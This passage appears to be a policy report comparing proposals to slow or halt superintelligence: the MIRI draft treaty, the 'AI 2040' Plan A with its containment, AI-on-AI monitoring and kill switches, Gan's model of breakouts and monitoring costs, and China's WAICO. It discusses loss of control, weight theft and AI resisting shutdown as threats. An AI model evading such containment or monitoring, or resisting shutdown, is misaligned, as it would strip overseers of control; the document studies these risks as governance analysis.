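Better algorithms would quickly make the compute limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. On that trend, a lawful training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match R1 after about 15 months, and a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in less than six years. To keep small clusters from becoming more dangerous, the parties would have to lower the limit of 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

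Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft would therefore restrict research as well. It would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites that inspectors do not monitor, and improvements to AI chips. If the technical body banned a line of research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs. If the ban cut the rate of progress to a third, lawful training would take 17 years to match Grok 4.

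Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The closest precedent they cite is American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has made certain information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

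AI research would be harder to contain because the relevant knowledge is already spread across companies and universities, and researchers can develop many new methods on fewer chips than the draft would monitor. The ban might still slow progress considerably because most scientists obey the law and would not want to work in secret.

A more serious difficulty is that AI has advanced since the treaty was drafted. The drafters wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research, and they wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to it. By November 2026, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027, based largely on METR's study of how far Anthropic had automated its own research.

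If existing models can do such research, it is dangerous to run them as well as to train new ones. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that the parties would then have to control what existing models do, which would require more invasive inspections. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to be stricter than the one they drafted.

### Outsiders and the use of force

States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they might still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members would keep their AI industries, subject to supervision, which gives other states a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing the treaty. It already admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the NPT.

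If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the offender had signed. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition" and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

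The draft treaty has clearer red lines than MAIM, because the parties would agree on them in advance. But its procedures are weakest in the most dangerous case, when the suspected violator is China or the United States. Either country could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its territory, because the whole Executive Council must approve such inspections. It could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and decide whether to accept the breach, leave the treaty or attack.

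The precedents for using force are not very reassuring. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, so a threat to bomb data centres in either country would be far less believable and far more dangerous.

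The drafters reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules make both deterrence and restraint more likely. They also expect that leaders who understood the danger would have little desire to cheat. In that case the contest is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too, and members would seldom need to use force against each other. The risk of war is greatest if one government signs without believing that superintelligence would be fatal.

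### Two countries with a veto

Other members would have little say. The United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone, while India or France could only make recommendations unless the Council admitted them. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it can respond quickly to new technology. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Even then, others could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not readily find historical precedent for such exit terms.

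A government that tracks chips and questions researchers to enforce the treaty could also use those powers against its domestic opponents. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. This comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider very unlikely. If they are right, the better defence of the treaty is that extinction would be worse than repression.

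### The lack of political will

Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. They also list its drawbacks: the world would give up useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would lose its technological lead. The loss of that lead makes it especially hard to win support for the treaty in Washington, where President Trump has rejected even a slowdown.

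In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and President Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice.

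Legislators and diplomats have done much less. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes Senator Sanders telling a forum that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in Congress. In September, leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions. The same week, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

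The drafters therefore outline a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then exchange confidential information each year about their most dangerous systems and the data centres that run them, and later test inspection methods before accepting any limits. These steps would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to a halt. But a slow approach conflicts with the drafters' warning that every year of delay leaves more chips to find and more capable models to control.

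### When a halt could end

Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They would also want a cautious AI project under global monitoring. However, the treaty has unlimited duration, and none of its 15 articles includes these conditions.

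Finke treats this as a problem to solve before anyone signs. He distinguishes relaxing an agreement, by raising the compute limit in steps, from ending it. A good test for when to relax it should above all track the real danger. It should also, in order of importance, leave states some freedom to decide, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties.

The parties would have to agree on why they stopped developing superintelligence before they could track the danger. A government that feared losing control of AI could resume once researchers had solved alignment. But a government that feared its rival's dominance might find the same breakthrough alarming, because the rival could then build a superintelligence that obeyed it.

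Each test Finke considers for ending the limit has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could estimate the chance of extinction with and without the limit, but governments might accept more risk than the experts would, or care more about unemployment. The parties could instead list technical problems that researchers must solve, such as proving mathematically that an AI system meets its safety requirements. Companies with money at stake would then work to satisfy the wording of the test, whether or not the danger had passed. Finke prefers a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions, which postpones the choice of test until the parties know more.

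He also differs from the MIRI drafters on withdrawal. He proposes four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have a longer notice period. His main worry is an outsider that suddenly catches up, whereas Scher and colleagues worry about a member that leaves in order to race. Four months might be too short to clear a large country of its AI chips, but a 12-month notice period would give an outsider time to build a frontier data centre and start training before the members were free to respond.

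## AI 2040: a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, proposes a course between pacing and a halt. The United States and China would develop AI under mutual inspection, pause for five years once AI matches top human experts, and wait until about 2040 to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the nonprofit. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people.

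AI 2040 presents its proposal, Plan A, as a year-by-year story with more than a dozen technical supplements. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments did nothing. The story's American leaders make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests.

### From the deal in 2029 to the restart in 2040

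The American president in the story fears an intelligence explosion, a sudden leap in capability once AI does AI research. Slowing only American companies would help China. China is behind, so it would benefit from an enforced agreement that keeps the two countries level, and the two governments make a deal in 2029.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of new chips at the few factories that can make them. They trace existing chips through sales records, then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The devices that would show auditors what the chips are doing need another year or two of development.

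In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. They must also publish their research, meaning "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it to Axios in *First look*. This lets companies in several countries reach the frontier and so helps prevent a monopoly, which AI 2040 also treats as a danger.

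In 2035 both countries stop development at AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Researchers may not yet know whether such systems are trustworthy, so the plan relies on containing them. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment during the pause, and development restarts in 2040. If researchers have not solved alignment by then, the pause can continue.

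### Costs, kill switches and the authors' own odds

About 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Each new data centre would then cost 0.1% to 1% more, or $30 million to $300 million for a $30 billion site.

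Astral Codex Ten estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. This is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, which leaves about 5% of today's frontier chips unaccounted for. By 2029 those chips would be a smaller share of a larger total, though smugglers would have had three more years to smuggle chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A reader objected that China could gain just by slowing the United States, even if its secret project failed. The objection holds if the slowdown harms China less than it harms the United States, which is likely under a plan that lets Chinese companies catch up.

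A long pause is also dangerous because factories would keep making chips, so a race that resumed after the deal collapsed could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. "AI 2040" therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's machines. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the data centres without killing anyone or attacking a nuclear power's territory. The arrangement resembles MAIM, except that both sides accept the vulnerability in advance. It is also why "AI 2040" favours progress from more chips over progress from better algorithms, which could not be destroyed in the same way.

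Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors see a 5% to 20% chance of something like Plan A happening. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a range of 3% to 15% for individual authors, and their estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the deal would have roughly an even chance of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even under Plan A, which he likens to Russian roulette, but thinks every alternative is worse.

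A deal in 2029 may come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion. In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Whether either government would sign

Friedman argues that a shared fear does not settle who gains from a deal. Plan A would give China American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse those terms. Beijing would see a version that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections would not make either version acceptable to the side it disadvantages. He also doubts that a president could bring private companies, Congress and the courts into line in about three years, or that the Communist Party would accept independent audits.

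In a forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic doubts that China would feel threatened enough to sign. China trails in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind always has more to gain from one. The critic accepted this, but the reply does not answer Friedman, because the side that is ahead must still agree.

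A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a deal could enrich the Chinese people but weaken Xi Jinping and his circle. Another replied that those leaders could lose everything if the United States won the race. That reply is persuasive only if the leaders expect the winner to take everything.

The forum critique also objects that Plan A explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would decide what to ban. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators are alarmed. The American president calls Xi, and after bargaining, threats and shouting, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic thinks no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without firmer rules for settling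 disputes.

The author who replied said he would welcome a better procedure, and that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. Similarly, Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War. Those allies cooperated despite distrusting each other, but neither held a switch that could wreck the other's economy.

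A government might also be tempted to use that switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety, since a country whose economy relied less on AI could benefit from destroying everyone's chips. As with MAIM, the trigger would be unclear, because the evidence of a dangerous project might be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts. Friedman adds that valuable, deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite seizure or a hasty attack during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia would have their own demands.

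Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited visits to civilian data centres. Kokotajlo's near-term advice is fairly similar. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which he expects would slow China too, and then invite China to match those rules.

### Objections to publishing everything

Plan A would let outsiders see almost everything that an AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. An employee of METR writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that when METR prepared a report on the risks at leading AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact what they had told it. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. With full openness, the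 employee argues, scientists could follow unexpected leads and check compliance by looking for themselves.

The same writer concedes that the policy would eliminate extremely valuable company secrets and much of the American lead, and expects governments will probably have to settle for outside audits.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers may discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which data centre inspectors would not notice. He would restrict who may learn about advanced methods, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied that this secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant added that if both governments secretly held a very efficient algorithm, either could run it without the other knowing.

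AI 2040 also predicts that publication will slow research, because companies will invest less in ideas that competitors can copy at once. But Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that regulation would have to cause most of the slowdown, which makes the lack of a procedure for agreeing on regulations more serious. Publication is also hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping progress reversible, since nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

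Inspection also raises a worry about privacy. According to the forum critique, governments could technically read almost everything people ask of AI, in an economy that runs on it. The plan would guarantee unrecorded use on only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion H100-equivalents without that guarantee. The author who replied said the plan would still work with far more private use, and that a race would concentrate power even more. Another commenter was unconvinced because the governments carrying out the plan could agree to drop the privacy rules. Nothing in Plan A would punish them for this, whereas they could lose their data centres for breaching the compute limits.

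### Too slow for some, too fast for others

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, slowing it down would only postpone useful inventions. Alexander accepts that he would then be wrong, but argues that if AI is as powerful as the plan assumes, even the slow path would be faster than most enthusiasts expect.

In the scenario, American output grows by just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review whose writer thinks annual growth of 30% to 60% is more likely. Americans live on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and only 8% of them still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. These numbers depend on cheap robots as well as capable software, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's blog called the economic forecasts "laughable" for ignoring how slowly people build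 physical things.

Alexander gives several reasons against an even slower pace. Arms agreements tend to break down, and the hidden 1.5% of chips might produce something dangerous after a decade or so. Chips and algorithms also improve, so inspectors would eventually have to look for a few scattered machines instead of giant data centres. A longer delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might help prevent.

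Other critics think Plan A permits far too much. One would stop at the capabilities of 2026 and spend 50 to 100 years putting them to use. Another doubts that people could live alongside millions of human-level AIs for years and still be in charge. The authors reply that if containment works only at a lower level of capability, the pause should come at that level. This is reasonable, but the two governments would have to identify that level before passing it.

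The most developed alternative in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement came from a reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so a collapse of the agreement would be much less dangerous. The reader doubts that officials could judge new algorithms quickly enough, whereas factories are easy to see. He imagines an Indian company publishing an innocent-looking improvement that rivals copy before American regulators understand it.

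"AI 2040" calls this option "plausibly as good or better". Its main reservation is that 100,000 hidden chips might be decisive in a world without AI, though they would give little advantage in a world full of it. The reader answered that hidden chips would wear out, and that a robot army would be conspicuous in a world without AI. This option goes further than the treaty drafted at MIRI, which keeps the factories, and persuading governments to sign it would be even harder.

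### How long a leader can pause alone

Even a deal that both governments wanted might not last five years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tests a pause of this kind with a mathematical model. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. The model has a leader and a follower, and the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and copying the leader closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* between them. If *a* stays constant and the leader stops, the follower catches up after

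*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying contributes 3.9 times as much as research and closes 13.2% of the gap each month, then *T* = ln(4.9) / 0.132, or about 12 months. This is longer than the leader's six-month lead because the follower slows down as there is less left to copy.

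A leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's main scenario, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the risk falls to 29%, and if both countries pause for that long, it falls to 27%. But these figures assume that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's AI. If both programmes run to completion, the risk with a lone pause is 94%.

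The leader cannot extend its pause beyond 12 months without being overtaken. Some milder rules make catastrophe more likely if the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

In Gan's examples, protecting algorithms also delays the follower more than slowing its hardware growth does. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Plan A would instead publish the algorithms.

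### Why more compute leaves less time to respond

During a mutual pause, neither side's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. The later a country breaks the agreement, the faster it can advance.

The effect is easiest to see between equals. Suppose a secret project gains a decisive lead once it has done the work that would take 12 months at the start of the pause. If it begins a year later, it has twice the research capacity and needs only about seven months. If it begins after two years, it needs less than four. For a project that begins in month *d*, the time available to respond is

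*w* = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months.

In the main example, where the follower starts six months behind, the time falls more slowly because copying does not speed up with compute. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breakout would therefore be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

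### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout, and whether both countries would pay for it. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that breaks out. If inspectors make an average of *m* discoveries a month, they catch a breakout within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they catch it, the other country restarts its own programme and both countries race.

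A country complies if the certain 2.5 is at least as good as the gamble:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)).

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, and *w* must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. Below that critical value, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperating adds to it.

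| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? | Response time between equals (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes | 9.3 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes | 7.0 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes | 5.2 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No | 3.9 |

In the example's 36-month pause, cooperation would last until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes the critical value. Between equally matched countries, it would last until month 12.4. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, after which the planned restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If a country needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. An agreement that also committed the follower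 to match the leader's safety research would last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and worth more.

Deterrence in this model is much weaker than most governments would want. At the start of the pause, monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout catches only 32% of breakouts in time. Catching 90% would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

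### What the model means for a five-year pause

The response time shortens because compute grows, but the exact dates depend on assumptions. Gan chose the values of cooperation, breakout and racing, and the burden of monitoring, without evidence to determine them. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that time shrinks too, the limit can fall to month 12.4.

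The model favours the cheating side by assuming that it wins if it overtakes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

The example also favours the agreement by assuming that an open race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, half the figure in the main scenario. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research makes racing less dangerous. With this higher risk, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

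With the original numbers, a five-year pause could be sustained for less than a third of its length. Extending Gan's equations to 60 months shows that even if monitoring cost half as much, the pause could be sustained only until about month 37. Near the end of the five years, the follower could catch up in about five weeks, and monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of the assumed price to deter it.

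Plan A's openness would have made the two countries more alike by 2035, which shortens the time to respond in this calculation. But its controls on chips could greatly lengthen that time, because Gan assumes that a cheat can use an entire national programme whose compute keeps growing. If a cheat had only the hidden 1.5% of its country's chips and could get no more, then by the square-root rule it would work at about 12% of full research capacity. Work that takes 12 months in the example between equals would take it nearly 12 years. A government could still seize its own audited data centres and race openly, in which case the pause would depend on whether its rival's kill switches worked.

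## China's proposals for global AI governance

Americans proposed Plan A, the MIRI treaty and Amodei's speed limit, all of which need China's consent. China's own proposals are mostly about countries that lack access to AI, and much less about the worry behind the American ones, that AI will advance too fast for anyone to control.

### Four proposals and what they require

China's first proposal was the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a statement of principles from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the United Nations later circulated as an official document. The ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the next conference, in July 2026, where China and 28 other countries founded an intergovernmental organisation.

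| Proposal | What it would oblige states to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Nothing binding. China asks states to keep AI under human control, test it according to risk and be prudent with military AI | Limits on capability or compute, inspections, penalties |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Nothing binding. Its 13 points favour shared infrastructure, data, standards and safety testing | The same, and military AI |
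| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement (July 2026) | Members pay annual contributions and give a year's notice before leaving | Military AI, and any ceiling on frontier models |
| Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026) | Nothing for other states. China promises training and technical aid | What counts as loss of control, and what states should do about it |

Of the five questions that an arms control agreement has to settle, China's documents deal at length only with who takes part.

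China's proposals come closest to verification in their passages on testing. In 2023 China called for a testing system based on levels of risk, and for AI that outsiders can review, monitor and trace. The 2025 plan adds information sharing about threats and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results. These platforms could be a useful start, because governments must agree on what to test for before they accept each other's results. But China did not specify who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that failed.

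### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

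The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article. It covers only civilian AI. Members are to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, build up open-source software and help one another acquire skills. One function is to run a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among members. None of the functions he lists involves restraining a frontier developer or inspecting a data centre.

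The organisation has a Council of all members and a Secretariat in Shanghai. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended, 18 votes could carry a decision, fewer than half the membership. Members' contributions follow the scale used by the Universal Postal Union. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes.

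The WAICO agreement will enter into force once three states ratify it. China's legislature voted to do so on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 countries were now founding members, and he promised to keep working to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, 2026). The agreement still needs two more ratifications. Magliveras warns that if few of the other signatories follow, WAICO could begin work as little more than an arrangement among three governments.

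### The United Nations and poorer countries

China has favoured making rules for AI through the UN since at least July 2023, when its ambassador addressed the Security Council on the subject. His recommendations, summarised in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), included equal access for developing countries and a Security Council study of AI's effects on conflict. In the initiative that autumn, China supported discussing a new international institution within the UN framework, and by 2025 it was calling the UN "the main channel".

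WAICO fits this position awkwardly because it stands outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. Chinese officials have called it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). Magliveras suggests that WAICO could adopt binding principles of its own, and that the UN, where nobody is drafting an AI treaty, would find them hard to ignore.

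China directs most of its offers to developing countries, which hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary from the National University of Singapore, contrasts China's emphasis on equal rights to develop AI with the European Union's emphasis on regulation. In his Shanghai speech, published as *Full text* (2026), Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, application centres run with six regional organisations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A plan that Chinese ministries issued the same day adds measures on data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

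These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, and China's open-weight models are probably worth more to the recipients than the money. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Johanna Costigan thinks such offers matter a great deal to leaders whose countries have no frontier laboratory, which, she points out, is most of the world.

### Opposition to technology blockades

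In the 2023 initiative, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Xi told the Shanghai conference that states should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. American chip controls are the obvious target. Amodei's entente of democracies would be the kind of exclusive group China opposes.

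The principle also makes it harder for China to join treaties it might otherwise accept. The MIRI draft, for example, would bar members from selling AI chips to non-members. China would struggle to defend that ban to the countries whose support it seeks while maintaining that all countries have an equal right to develop AI.

China does not strictly follow the principle itself. In 2025 it unilaterally imposed rare-earth controls against the same supply chain, and its draft rule on sharing frontier models abroad would create another barrier. Equal rights can also be compatible with limits on development. In the same initiative, China asks for "equal rules for all countries", which a ceiling binding both the United States and China would satisfy.

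Some Chinese analysts also use chips to judge American intentions. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. It argues that, from Beijing's point of view, buying Nvidia's H200 on American terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. Those terms include the revenue share and testing in the United States, and the testing raises fears of tampering.

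### What Beijing means by human control

Chinese officials have said for years that AI must stay "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, explains in the DigiChina collection that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A call for controllable AI may therefore have little to do with preventing AI systems from resisting shutdown.

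In his speech, Xi asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of that danger in connection with AI specifically. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. But Arcesati is unsure that China's leaders share the concerns of alignment researchers. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, defined human control broadly enough to include preserving human judgment in an age of AI.

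Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, notes that safety used to come near the end of Chinese leaders' speeches or get only a perfunctory mention. In Shanghai, Xi made it the second of his four main points and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The conference's closing document also called for countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). No comparable Chinese text from 2023 or 2025 singled out frontier models in this way; the initiative and the action plan treat AI as one broad technology.

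### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The Chinese state's published plans are mostly about spreading the use of AI, whereas the case for racing assumes that China would build superintelligence first if it could. Under the AI Plus programme of August 2025, the government wants smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In Shanghai, Xi described AI as an engine of growth that is moving "from the digital world into the physical world", and spoke of factories, homes and traditional industries.

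Spending figures support the same conclusion. American private investment in AI is about 23 times China's, according to Stanford figures quoted by the Fudan centre in its study of the Xi-Trump meeting. The centre suggests that Washington's deepest worry has shifted from a Chinese OpenAI to the possibility that China might let others build the most powerful model and still be the first to use AI throughout its economy. This is close to the route to power that Jeffrey Ding describes.

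Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Private investment figures leave out public money, such as the 60-billion-yuan fund (about $8 billion) that Beijing set up for the AI industry in January 2025. Low spending on frontier models may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. And China's official policy since 2017 has been to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with being content to come second.

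Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the state. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the goal, when the company was planning to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Such statements help to attract engineers and investors, as they do for American companies. But they also show that a government with no superintelligence programme could acquire one quickly by backing companies that already want to build it.

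Since 2023, developers in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, and officials have used these assessments largely to police content. Lu finds that Chinese regulators still concentrate on applications and impose only modest requirements on the underlying models, but a voluntary safety framework that Chinese standards bodies revised in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, and DeepSeek's new approval step for open weights is an early example.

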